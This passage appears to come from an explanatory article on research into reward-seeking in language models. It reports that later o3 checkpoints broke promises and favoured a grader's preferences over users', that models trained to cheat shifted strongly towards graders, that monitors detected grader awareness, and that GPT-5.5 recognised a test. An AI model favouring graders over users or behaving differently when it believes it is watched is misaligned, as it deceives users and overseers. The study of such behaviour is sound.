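Before it was given any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty therefore accounted for most of the difference, even though they also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, probably because both mentioned honesty repeatedly.

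The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more strongly than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the models more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

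A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a check of the method on models that others had trained to cheat. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the one examined earlier, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly shifted far less.

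These results come from one training run of one model family, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. They also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. But there are signs of something similar in Claude Opus 4.8. Using a monitor that reads activations, Anthropic found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes.

The model's mentions of goblins can be explained without assuming that it represents the grader, because a reward can make a word more likely either way. The habit also persisted in everyday chats with no obvious sign of grading. Nobody has reported testing directly whether beliefs about the grader matter, by training one copy of the model on documents about a grader that likes creature metaphors and another on documents about a grader that dislikes them.

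Reward-seeking could be one reason safety training sometimes fails to generalise. A model trained against a bad behaviour may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an earlier study, in which safety training generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

An assessor cannot settle the matter by describing a grader in the prompt and watching what the model does. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. The researchers' method requires training the model further, which an outside assessor usually cannot do with a commercial product. The assessor can ask the developer whether it has run such a test and on which saved versions of the model, since the early version of o3 gave little indication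 of how the late version would behave.
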